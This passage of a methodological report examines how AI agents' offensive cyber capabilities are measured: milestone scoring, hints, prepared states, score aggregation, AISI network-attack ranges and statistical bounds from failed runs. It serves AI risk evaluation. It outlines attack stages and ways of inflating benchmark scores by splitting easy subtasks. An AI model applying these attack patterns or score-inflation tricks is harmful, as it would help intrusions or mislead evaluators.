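For milestones that an agent never passed, Phuong's team had a human expert choose the agent's messages. Each time the agent had to act, the model wrote N possible messages, and the evaluator sorted them from most to least probable according to the model. The expert read down the list and picked the first message that seemed likely to make progress, and the agent continued from there.

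The evaluator then has to discount the result for the expert's help. If the expert picks message number i, the step counts as having a probability of

1/(i(i + 1))

which is 1/2 for the first message, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. The estimate for the task is the product over all the steps. The fractions add up to 1 over an endless list, so they form a probability distribution over positions, and the method treats the expert's choice as supplying log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of information.

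Højmark and colleagues compare this with importance sampling, in which a researcher samples from a distribution that produces the rare event more often, then weights each result by its true probability divided by its probability under that distribution. If nearly every message the model writes would make progress, the expert is barely helping and the weight should be close to 1. But their method never gives a step a weight above 1/2, because even the first message on the list counts as one bit of help.

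An agent that makes progress 95% of the time at each of ten steps, and can't recover from a mistake, will finish about 60% of its runs. But if the expert accepts the first message every time, the method gives 1/1,024, or about 0.1%.

In the simplest of the ten tasks, the agent submits the number 1, doubles it, and repeats. GPT-3.5-turbo succeeded in 96% of runs, but the expert best-of-N estimate was 0.4%, the product of eight factors of 1/2, one for each milestone. All ten estimates were below even the strict rate and had little relation to task difficulty. The researchers used three expert-guided runs per task, with 16 messages at each step, and left failed runs out of the average, which should have raised the estimates.

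No formula could convert the method's score into a success rate, because an evaluator can give an easy task the same score as a hard one by adding enough trivial steps. For example, requiring an agent to print "hello world" after finishing an easy task adds another bit and halves the estimate, but hardly changes the chance of success. Weighting each step by the share of messages that make progress would be more natural, but the expert would then have to judge every message instead of stopping at the first good one.

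### Subtask lists as hints

Expert best-of-N discounts too heavily for help. Evaluators who give an agent a list of subtasks often make no discount at all.

The best-known early example is *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a set of 40 tasks from professional-level capture-the-flag competitions, in which contestants break into a system to find a hidden string called a flag. *Cybench* adds a series of questions to each task, ending with "What is the flag?", and compares how often agents find the flag with and without these questions.

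One of their tasks shows how a question can give away the answer to an earlier one. The second question asks which file contains the flaw that lets an attacker bypass the login. In the run they describe, GPT-4o got this wrong. The third question asks for the vulnerable operator in "google2fa.php", which is the answer to the second. The agent got the third right and went on to find the flag. An evaluator who treated the second question as a necessary subtask would have counted this run as a failure, even though the agent captured the flag. But the third question had given the agent the file name, which an agent working on its own wouldn't have been given.

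When each agent had one attempt per task, the questions had mixed effects. Four of the eight models found more flags with them, three found fewer and one found the same number. Together, the models found 35 flags with the questions and 31 without. The effect was more consistent when agents had three attempts. Across two models and four types of agent software, the questions helped in six of eight combinations and made no difference in two, and the total rose from 51 flags to 64. In one of those combinations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than two hours. Without the questions, no agent had solved a task that took humans longer than 11 minutes.

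Some of this gain may have come from extra steps. Agents had 15 steps for a whole task without the questions but five steps per question with them, so a task with five questions allowed 25 steps. Scores on individual questions were far higher than success rates on whole tasks. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 46.8% of the questions correctly but found 10% of the flags, whether or not it was given the questions.

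Those are old models. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a specialised cybersecurity model, reports that the strongest models now solve more than 80% of the 33 challenges in its version of the test when given three attempts of hundreds of steps each. Because these scores no longer separate the best models, the researchers switched to scoring 171 subtasks, with one attempt at each.

Later tests with stronger hints show larger effects. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) gave agents write-ups in which people explain how they solved a challenge, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate rose from 36.2% to 46.4%. Even with a write-up, the agent failed more than half the time, so a hint doesn't remove the work of carrying out an attack.

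By contrast, hints doubled one of the success rates in *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on 15 real web applications and eight simulated company networks. It offers agents three levels of information. For a web application, the first level gives only its address, the second adds which pages are vulnerable, and the third adds the type of flaw on each page. For a network, the second level adds a map, and the third adds specific known flaws and other hints. With more concrete hints, the success rate of GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software rose from 16.1% to 33.0% on the web tasks and from 31.7% to 46.3% on the networks.

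If an analyst treats breaking into a web application and spreading through a network as two steps of one attack, multiplying the rates gives 5.1% without the hints and 15.3% with them. The comparison shows how the effects of hints at each step compound, but neither figure is a real success rate, since the two sets of tasks use different targets.

The higher figure, from the test with hints, is sometimes the right one to use. That test is closer to the real situation if the threat is a skilled attacker who already knows which page is vulnerable. If the threat is an agent working alone, the evaluator needs the test without hints.

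### Starting from someone else's result

A supplied result can help an agent even when nobody intends it as a hint. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find a security flaw in a large open-source program, write an input that crashes the program, and then repair the flaw without breaking anything else. The work is defensive, but it is unusually good evidence about prepared states because it also tests the repair step separately, giving the agent a working crash input and the crash report.

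Their results allow a check of the milestone method on recent models. The milestone estimate is the share of complete runs in which the agent produced a crash, multiplied by the repair rate when the agent starts from the supplied crash. The repair rate after the agent's own crash is the share of complete successes divided by the share of runs with a crash. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Produced a crash | Repaired, own crash | Repaired, supplied crash | Milestone estimate | Complete runs |
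|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.1 | 58.6 | 77.4 | 14.0 | 10.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.9 | 77.1 | 82.3 | 20.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.6 | 76.4 | 77.6 | 23.0 | 22.6 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 30.2 | 68.5 | 58.5 | 17.7 | 20.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.7 | 95.5 | 84.1 | 33.4 | 37.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4 | 92.4 | 83.0 | 39.3 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.9 | 97.1 | 87.1 | 59.1 | 65.9 |

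Each agent here ran in its developer's software with a limit of 90 minutes and $10 per run. The first four models were tested on 615 flaws and the last three on 920.

For Sonnet 4.5, the supplied crash made the repair easier, and the milestone estimate is about a third too high. For the three newest models, the agents did better with their own crashes than with supplied ones, and the estimates are about a tenth too low. These errors are small compared with the gap for Opus 4.5 between 82.3% on repairs alone and 19.2% on the whole task. That gap comes mostly from leaving out the search for a flaw, which multiplying by the crash rate accounts for.

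Two opposing effects are probably at work. An agent that has spent most of its time and money finding a flaw has less left for the repair. Shi and colleagues report that more than half of Opus 4.5's runs ended because they reached the cost limit. But an agent that finds its own flaw can choose which flaw to repair, and it will tend to find the easier ones. About two-thirds of GPT-5.4's successful repairs did not fix the flaw the researchers had in mind.

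To treat results from prepared states as an upper limit on risk, an evaluator must assume that success rates in real use will be no higher. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption. They require it to hold after every possible history of what the agent has seen and done, and they point out that the evaluation itself does not test it. In the table, GPT-5.2-Codex and the three newest models all repaired flaws more often from their own crashes than from the supplied ones, so a limit based on the supplied crashes would have been too low for all four.

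### Clean histories and real mistakes

A prepared state includes the files, the systems, and the agent's record of its earlier steps. Evaluators who write those steps themselves usually write them without mistakes, which can change how the agent behaves afterwards.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simple task in which a model looks up numbers in a list and keeps a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured its accuracy on the 100th turn. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even in larger models. An evaluator who tested a late subtask with a perfect history would therefore have overestimated these models. The effect disappeared in models that reason at length before answering, as most leading models now do.

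Reasoning may help less when a mistake has changed something outside the conversation. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that leave out a filter or use a wrong ID early in a task, then build on the faulty result as though it were correct. A clean prepared state removes both the faulty result and the agent's memory of producing it.

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) varied the record and the world separately. In one experiment, they had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over from agents at 319 points where the agent had entered a wrong value in a plan. They measured the share of the next few entries, usually including the wrong one, that the new model got right. When they rewrote the record to show that the correct value had been entered, but left the wrong one in the plan, this share fell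 from 50% to 44%. When they left the record alone and added a note that described the error and gave the correct value, the share rose to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length.

In a second experiment, an agent had just changed something in a database. The researchers either kept the change or undid it, then showed the next model a message reporting either success or failure. When they had undone the change, a message reporting success cut the rate of completing the whole task from 45% to 28%. When they had kept it, the same message raised the rate from 38% to 49%.

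An evaluator who copies the files from a human solution but leaves the agent with a mismatched history may make the next subtask harder. Adding an accurate summary of the problem may make it easier. Making the agent's history match its environment removes the first error, but the resulting state can still be unlike the ones agents produce. In the runs from which Pakhomov and colleagues took their 319 states, agents declared the task finished 1,074 times. In 393 of those cases, the plan contained a wrong value that was confirmed as entered in the agent's own record. To measure how an agent handles such errors, an evaluator has to leave them in the starting state.

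## Combining subtask results into one figure

In a hypothetical task, an agent has to pass five subtasks in sequence, with pass rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. Each rate is conditional on passing the earlier subtasks and was measured from realistic starting states. Even if these measurements are correct, an evaluator could report the agent's ability as 72% (the mean), 30% (the lowest rate) or 14% (the product), depending on the rule used to combine them.

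### Five rules and what they suit

The mean of the five rates is 0.72. Averaging lets good results on four subtasks offset a bad result on the other, which is reasonable when the subtasks measure separate skills, such as knowledge of each stage of an attack. In a chain, though, an agent that can't get past the fourth subtask gains nothing from being good at the fifth.

The share of subtasks passed in complete runs differs from the mean of the subtask pass rates. An agent that stops at its first failure passes the first subtask in 90% of runs, the second in 72%, the third in 50%, the fourth in 15% and the fifth in 14%. On average it passes 2.4 of the five, or 48%. The mean of the rates is higher because it gives full weight to the 0.9 on the last subtask, which only 15% of runs reach. Both figures measure progress rather than the chance of finishing, which is 14%.

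A weighted mean counts some subtasks more than others. If a human expert would need 1, 1, 2, 15 and 1 hours for the five subtasks, weighting by hours gives 0.43. This suits a question about how much of an expert's work the agent could take over. But the result depends heavily on the weights. Giving the fourth subtask a fifth of the weight instead of three-quarters would raise the figure to 0.72 with the same test results.

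The minimum is 0.30, the pass rate on the hardest subtask. In a chain of necessary subtasks, the end-to-end success rate can't be higher than this. The minimum is close to the true rate when the agent almost always passes the other subtasks, and it shows where a defender could do most to stop an attack. Here it is more than twice the true rate because the agent sometimes fails the other four subtasks too.

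The product of the subtask success rates is 0.136. By the chain rule, this is the end-to-end success rate if every subtask is necessary and each rate is conditional on passing the earlier subtasks. The product is the only one of these calculations that estimates the chance of completing the whole task, so it is the most affected when either condition fails.

All-or-nothing scoring avoids the calculation. The evaluator runs the whole task many times and scores each run 1 or 0, by strict or outcome grading. Over enough runs, the average here would approach 0.136. That average already reflects any connection between the subtasks, so the evaluator doesn't have to know about it.

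All-or-nothing scoring gives a near miss the same zero as a run that never got started. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, gives two examples. In one set of tests, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), often completed the reconnaissance or an early stage of exploitation but solved no challenges. Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, made meaningful progress on a harder set but solved none of it.

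### How splitting moves each figure

An evaluator could split the first subtask into halves that the agent passes equally often, each with a pass rate of √0.9, or about 0.95. Splitting the fourth subtask the same way gives each half a pass rate of √0.3, or about 0.55. The table shows how each figure changes, even though the agent and the task stay the same.

| Combination rule | Five subtasks | First (easy) subtask cut in two | Fourth (hard) subtask cut in two |
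|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Mean weighted by hours | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Product | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.136 |

Splitting the first subtask into ten parts instead of two would raise the mean to 0.90. A developer could therefore make a model look more capable, or its progress look faster, by splitting the easy part of a task into more subtasks.

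Splitting a subtask in two changes the mean for two reasons. If every subtask counts equally, that part of the work now counts twice. The split also replaces one pass rate with two higher ones, because each half is easier than the whole. Weighting by hours removes the extra weight, because the halves share the original subtask's hours, but it leaves the higher pass rates. The weighted mean therefore rises to 0.61 when the evaluator splits the fourth subtask. The minimum rises for the same reason, so even a claim about the hardest step depends on how much work the evaluator includes in each step.

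Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* proposes a rule that handles some of this better. It rates the difficulty of a cyberattack scenario for human experts, usually on a scale from 0 to 10, before anyone tests a model on it. If the n steps have difficulties s₁ to sₙ, and O is a score for planning the whole operation, then

scenario difficulty = O/5 + ln(e^s₁ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

The hardest step affects the score most. If planning is ignored, a scenario with one step of difficulty 5 scores 5.00, and adding a step of difficulty 1 raises it only to 5.01. A step of difficulty 0 adds nothing, so an evaluator can't change the score by padding the list with trivial steps. But ten steps of difficulty 3 score 5.3, which moves the scenario from Irregular's "easy" band to its "medium" band. In a ten-step example based on the Russian hacking group APT29, the hardest step scores 3.4 and the whole scenario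 scores 5.4, including about 0.8 from planning.

Irregular also publishes the individual step scores, because an average would hide which steps are hard. Its rule is useful for choosing and describing tests, but it doesn't produce a success rate. An evaluator who wants one still has to multiply the step success rates or run the whole task.

### When steps succeed or fail together

Multiplication goes wrong when the evaluator uses average step rates in place of conditional ones. Imagine an attack with four steps and two kinds of target, equally common. On easy targets the agent passes each step 90% of the time, and on hard ones 10%. An evaluator who tests every step from prepared states on both kinds of target finds an average pass rate of 0.5 at each step and multiplies them:

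0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

The true rate is the average of the two kinds of target:

(0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴)/2 = 0.328

The estimate is only about a fifth of the true rate because half of the fourth-step tests are on hard targets, while an agent that reaches the fourth step in a real attack is almost certainly attacking an easy one. The correct conditional rates for the four steps are 0.50, 0.82, 0.89 and 0.90, and their product is 0.328. An evaluator can get the same answer by multiplying the step rates for each target and then averaging the products.

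Multiplying average success rates can greatly underestimate the chance of completing every step when tasks vary widely in difficulty. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports results for coding agents run ten times on each of 500 software repair tasks. One agent succeeded in 34.4% of runs. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have succeeded in five runs out of five on about 0.5% of them (0.344⁵), but the measured figure was 15.5%. For a stronger agent with a success rate of 63.5%, the same calculation gives 10%, compared with a measured 49.1%. These are repeated runs of one task rather than successive steps, but multiplying averages across steps would introduce the same error.

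*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* separates the uncertainty in an average into two parts. Adding runs reduces the noise within each task, but only adding tasks reduces the uncertainty from differences between tasks. In the four-step example, an evaluator who drew ten targets at random would get an average end-to-end rate with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, even with unlimited runs on each target. If the targets were unrepresentative, more runs would not correct the resulting error.

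Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which one hidden factor decides every step. This might be whether the target runs the one version of a program that the agent knows how to attack. The factor is favourable with probability r, and the agent passes every step if it is favourable and fails every step otherwise. When two steps are each tested from a fresh start, each has a pass rate of r, and multiplying the two rates gives r². But an agent that has passed the first step is certain to pass the second, so its true success rate for both is r. If r is 0.1, the true rate is 10% and the product is 1%. With five steps, the true rate is still 10%, but the product is 0.001%.

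The minimum gives the right answer here, although in the first example it was more than double the true rate. This case also shows why a limit on average step rates doesn't limit the end-to-end rate. The average chance of passing the second step is r, but the chance is 1 in every run that reaches that step.

Connections between steps can also make the product too high. Targets with weak outer defences might have strong internal ones, and vice versa. Suppose that on half the targets the agent passes the first step of an attack with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, and that these probabilities are swapped on the other half. The average pass rate for each step is again 0.5, so the product is 0.25, but the true rate of passing both steps is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

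### When steps compete for time and context

Even on a single target, time spent on one step can leave too little for another. For example, an agent might have a ten-hour limit and two steps that each independently take it four or eight hours, with equal probability. When each step is tested separately with the full ten hours, the agent always passes, so the product of the two success rates is 1. In a complete run, it finishes only if both steps take four hours, which happens 25% of the time.

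Steps also compete for money and memory. An AI model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, and a long attempt at an early step can push out details that a later step needs. Evaluators can remove this competition by starting each step with a short, clean history and a fresh budget, as Shi and colleagues did when they tested repairs separately.

One evaluation can contain both kinds of error. A mix of easy and hard targets pushes the true rate above the product of the average step rates, and shared budgets push it below. The step rates alone don't show which effect is larger, so an evaluator needs at least some complete runs.

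### "The Last Ones"

The best-known test that reports both step counts and complete runs is "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built it. The network has four subnets (separate sections) and about 20 machines. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the agent starts without passwords and must find weaknesses, steal credentials and move from machine to machine to reach a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, which TechInformed describes as checkpoints in a largely sequential path, and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them all.

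The network is easier to attack than many real ones. Nobody defends it, the agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and it starts with network access. The steps in each run share a limit of 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), or about three million per step, so using more tokens on one step leaves fewer for the others. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, models kept making progress as the limit rose, so it probably kept some of them from getting further.

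In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. In July AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in 10 attempts, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. The Decoder reported that the strongest models by then finished six or seven times out of ten.

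The last column of the table below comes from a simplified calculation that assumes all 32 steps are equally hard and a run ends at its first failure. Under those assumptions, an agent that averages 16 steps would pass each step about 95.3% of the time and finish a little over 20% of its runs.

| Model | Average steps (of 32) | Share of steps | Complete runs in ten | Complete runs if all steps were equally hard |
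|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 50% | 0 | 2.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 53% | 1 | 2.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 22 | 69% | 3 | 4.6 |
| Most capable US models (July) | 28.5 | 89% | 6 or 7 for the strongest | 8.0 |

The average steps in April suggested a moderate improvement, from half of the attack to about two-thirds, while the complete runs suggested that an attack that had seemed impossible was now feasible. The complete runs bear more directly on whether an attacker could take over this network, but the step counts contain more information about the difference between the two models because they use every run. All three complete runs came from Mythos Preview, though there was about a 10% chance of that even if the two models were equally likely to finish.

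Treating the share of steps completed as a per-step pass rate would greatly underestimate the chance of finishing the attack. Multiplying 0.69 by itself 32 times gives a chance of roughly one in 160,000, but Mythos Preview finished three times in ten. In a largely sequential attack, most of the steps an agent misses are ones it never reached, so they provide little evidence of how often it would have passed them.

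The simple calculation gives a much better estimate, but it is too high in every row. With ten runs per model, chance could explain any one of these gaps. Since they all go the same way, the steps probably aren't equally hard, and the hardest ones come late enough for an agent to complete many steps first. For example, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that the step count doesn't show whether a model lacks the skill for a particular step or can't keep a long operation going.

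The averages also don't show how much the runs differed. Mythos Preview's ten runs totaled about 220 steps, and the three complete runs account for 96 of them. The seven incomplete runs therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. By the same calculation, Kimi K3's nine incomplete runs averaged about 15.

A single complete run can change what evaluators conclude about a model. Kimi K3 completed one run, and NIST concluded from it that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself. Opus 4.6 completed none, so its results wouldn't support the same conclusion, even though Kimi K3 got only one step further on average. If the two models had been equally likely to finish, a single success between them would have gone to Kimi K3 half the time. NIST's conclusion about Kimi K3 is sound because the model did finish, but the same results don't show that Opus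 4.6 is unable to finish.

By May, AISI had received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10. The April version had failed "Cooling Tower", but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching the equipment, so its score of zero was no evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts when AISI first reported on it and 3 of 10 in the May report.

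### Why steady gains can look like a sudden jump

If an agent passes each of k equally hard steps with probability q, it finishes with probability q^k. For 32 steps, raising q by 1% of its value multiplies the chance of finishing by 1.01³², or about 1.37. The table shows what happens when each new model fails half as often per step as the one before, under the same assumptions as the earlier calculation.

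| Failure rate per step | Average steps (of 32) | Chance of finishing | Chance that ten runs show no success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 0.08% | 99% |
| 10% | 8.7 | 3.4% | 71% |
| 5% | 15.3 | 19% | 12% |
| 2.5% | 21.7 | 44% | 0.3% |
| 1.25% | 26.2 | 67% | Below 0.01% |

The average number of steps completed rises fairly evenly. An evaluator who runs each model ten times and counts only complete runs will probably see no successes from the first two models, then about two, four and seven from the next three. Using only ten runs per model makes the change look even more abrupt, because the lowest possible score above zero is 10%.

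The danger still rises sharply when complete runs start to succeed, because an attacker gains little from the first 20 steps of an attack that fails at the 21st. Given the arithmetic, however, this jump doesn't prove that the model suddenly acquired a new ability, and a long series of zeros is poor evidence that the next model will also score zero.

The results of April 2026 roughly fit this pattern. On the simple calculation, the rise from 16 steps to 22 means the failure rate per step roughly halved, from 4.7% to 2.4%. But progress may also have sped up. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend on a set of shorter, separate tasks. AISI couldn't tell whether this was a one-time jump or a faster trend. The same effect applies to these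 tasks too, because a task that takes an expert many hours is also a chain of steps.

A later jump is harder to explain by steady gains. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes a tougher network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two models in the title solved it in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. For a chain of equally hard steps, going from a 5% chance of finishing to 95% requires the failure rate per step to fall by a factor of more than 50. Unless there were so few runs that the true success rates could be much less extreme, the attack more likely depended on one or two very hard problems, or on a general ability that determined success on most of the steps at once. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives some support for this, reporting that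 the models had to conduct security research and devise new techniques, which AISI had not seen on any of its earlier ranges.

AISI gave the agents only one objective, recovering the scrambled password of the research network's administrator. A score on that objective can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol failed at the first obstacle or the last. AISI also intended agents to break into the outer machines before reaching the protected internal services, but a misconfigured router let an agent skip that step. A run that took this shortcut still gets full credit, even though the network was easier to enter than AISI meant it to be.

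## Allowing for repeated attempts and for records with no success

When subtask success rates can validly be multiplied, their product is the chance that one run of the task succeeds. But attackers can usually try again, so a risk estimate also needs assumptions about how many attempts they have (the attempt budget) and how much progress a failed attempt erases (the reset rule).

### Retrying a subtask and retrying the whole task

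If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. AI researchers call this pass@k, where k is the number of tries. (Here n stands for the tries, because k will stand for the number of milestones.)

Suppose a task has four necessary subtasks, and an agent passes each one 20% of the time. The agent's chance of finishing depends on what it may retry.

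| What the agent may do | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| Make one complete run | 0.16% |
| Make ten complete runs, each ending at the first failure | 1.6% |
| Make 40 subtask attempts, returning to the start after each failure | 4.7% |
| Try each subtask up to ten times, keeping all progress | 63% |
| Make 40 subtask attempts in any proportion, keeping all progress | 97% |

The 63% is the chance of passing one subtask within ten tries, 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%, raised to the fourth power. An evaluator who measures pass@10 on each subtask and multiplies the results is assuming that a failure uses up an attempt but doesn't undo earlier progress. Ten runs of the whole task give a 1.6% chance of success, but they use only about 12 subtask attempts on average, because most end at the first subtask. With 40 subtask attempts, the chance is 4.7% if every failure sends the agent back to the start and 97%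 if it never loses progress.

These figures assume that the agent has the same 20% chance on every target. For a set of problems, *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) defines pass@k by calculating the chance of at least one success in k attempts for each problem, then averaging. If the agent always succeeds on a fifth of targets and never on the rest, this method gives 20% for ten tries at the same target, while putting the average success rate of 20% into the formula gives 89%. The 89% figure is right for an attacker who doesn't care which company is hit and picks a new target at random after each failure. An attempt budget should therefore specify whether the attacker can change targets.

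Most sets of problems are less extreme. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of still having failed after n tries is 1/(n + 1), or 9% after ten tries and 1% after a hundred. For a single problem with a 50% success rate, that chance is 0.1% after ten tries. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that this slower decline, a power law, depends on how many problems have success rates close to zero. Extrapolating from an average rate overstates how much an attacker gains by retrying the same targets.

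### What a record of failures rules out

For the most dangerous tasks, the agent often never succeeds at all. The evaluator can then calculate an upper bound, the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record. An agent with success rate p fails N independent runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. For 97.5% confidence, the evaluator rejects every p that makes this probability less than 0.025, which leaves

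p ≤ 1 − 0.025^(1/N)

or roughly 3.7/N. At 95% confidence it is roughly 3/N, which drug-safety specialists know as the rule of three, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Nuclear engineers use the same calculation. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, describe how the protection system at Britain's Sizewell B power station underwent 5,000 simulated emergencies. The test was meant to support a claim, at 99% confidence, that the system would fail no more than once in a thousand emergencies. There a failure is the dangerous event, whereas in a dangerous-capability test it is a success.

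The bound is weaker than it may sound if the attacker can also make many attempts. The highest success rate that N failures leave open at 97.5% confidence would give an attacker a 97.5% chance of at least one success in N further attempts. Ten failed runs therefore can't rule out that an attacker with ten tries is almost certain to succeed. That is the worst case, but an evaluator who began by treating every success rate as equally likely would still, after ten failures, put the chance of at least one success in the next ten tries at 48%. Showing with 97.5% confidence that an attacker has at most a 1% chance of ever succeeding takes about 367 failed complete runs for each attempt the attacker can make.

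Deployment can involve far more attempts than any test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the example of a model that behaves safely in a small trial but reveals dangerous information when it processes billions of requests. They estimate each test query's probability of producing the unwanted behavior, then extrapolate from the largest of these probabilities. Their forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The method needs a probability for each query, which is harder to get for a long agent run than for a single answer.

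An evaluator also learns more from a failure when a dangerous agent would have been likely to succeed. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, compares two hypotheses, one with twice the harm rate of the other. If the higher rate is 1%, 520 trials without harm shift the odds nearly fourteenfold toward the safer hypothesis. If it is 1 in 10,000, the same 520 trials shift the odds by less than 3%, while a single harmful result would nearly double the odds of the more dangerous hypothesis. By contrast, if a dangerous model would pass a test 90% of the time and a safe one 10%, a single failure shifts the odds ninefold toward the model being safe.

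Testing subtasks is useful because an agent that completes a four-step task 1% of the time must pass at least one step at least 32% of the time, so repeated failures at every step would be surprising.

### How splitting tightens the bound

Suppose that this agent passes each of the four steps 32% of the time. If an evaluator gives it 40 complete runs, the chance that all of them fail is about 67%. If the evaluator instead tests each step separately, with ten runs from a prepared state, the chance that all 40 runs fail is about one in four million. Forty failures would therefore rule out a 32% pass rate on every step if the steps were tested separately, but not if the runs were complete.

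The general bound follows from the same reasoning. Let the evaluator spread N runs equally over k milestones with pass rates p₁ to p_k. The chance that every run fails is

[(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_k)]^(N/k)

The evaluator keeps every set of rates for which this chance is at least 0.025, then looks for the largest product p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k among them. The product is largest when all the rates are equal, because for a given chance of producing the record, making the rates unequal lowers their product. With equal rates, the chance of the record is (1 − p)ᴺ for any k. Each rate can then be at most 1 − 0.025^(1/N), and so

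end-to-end success rate ≤ [1 − 0.025^(1/N)]ᵏ

For 40 failed runs, the number in square brackets is 0.088.

| Milestones | Failed runs at each | Upper bound on success in one complete run | About one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 8.8% | 11 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.78% | 129 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.006% | 16,600 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.0000004% | 276 million |

With 40 milestones and one failed run at each, the bound would be below one in 10⁴², and 40 failures are too little evidence to justify that much confidence.

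The gain comes entirely from assuming that the milestone rates multiply. Bishop and Povyakalo avoid this assumption because different software components can share a fault. Their bound is ln(1/α)/N_min, where 1 − α is the confidence level. To find N_min, the analyst lists the groups of components that would make the system fail if they all failed, adds up the tests in each group, and takes the smallest total. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that a chain of milestones has the same logic as a system that fails only when every component fails, with each passed milestone corresponding to a failed component. The only group then contains all 40 tests, so the bound is 9.2% in every row of the table.

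If one hidden factor, such as the program version in the earlier example, decides every milestone, an agent that succeeds on 8.8% of targets has a 2.5% chance of failing all 40 runs, each on a different target, however the evaluator divides the task. That 8.8% success rate is about 1,500 times the four-milestone bound.

Runs at the same milestone may also not be independent, for instance because they all start from one prepared state with an unusual obstacle. Salako and Zhao (2022) show in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* how an assessor can include doubts about independence in the calculation and still get a conservative bound from a failure-free record.

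### Priors that depend on the number of subtasks

Bayesian estimates start from a prior, which describes beliefs about the success rate before the test. A common choice is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely and has a mean of one half. If an evaluator gives each of k milestones its own independent uniform prior, the prior mean for the whole task is 2⁻ᵏ. That is 50% for an undivided task, 6.25% for four milestones and 0.1% for ten. The prior probability that the agent's success rate on the whole task is above one half falls from 50% with one milestone to 0.6% with four.

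The evaluator may have chosen these priors to express ignorance about each milestone, but together they amount to a strong belief that the agent will fail the whole task. When the data contain few successes, that belief strongly affects the estimate. After 40 failed runs on an undivided task, the estimated mean success rate is 1/42, or 2.4%. After ten failures at each of four milestones, the estimate is (1/12)⁴, or about one in 21,000. To start the four-milestone estimate from a mean of 50%, the evaluator would have to give each milestone a prior mean of 84%.

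Reliability engineers have known about this problem for decades. Mosleh and Bier (1992), in *On Decomposition and Aggregation Error in Estimation*, warned that an estimate can change significantly with how finely analysts divide a quantity, and with how they recombine the parts. Azaiez and Bier (1996), in *Aggregation Error in Bayesian Analysis of Reliability Systems*, wrote that a Bayesian analysis of a whole system is extremely unlikely to agree exactly with a Bayesian analysis of its components.

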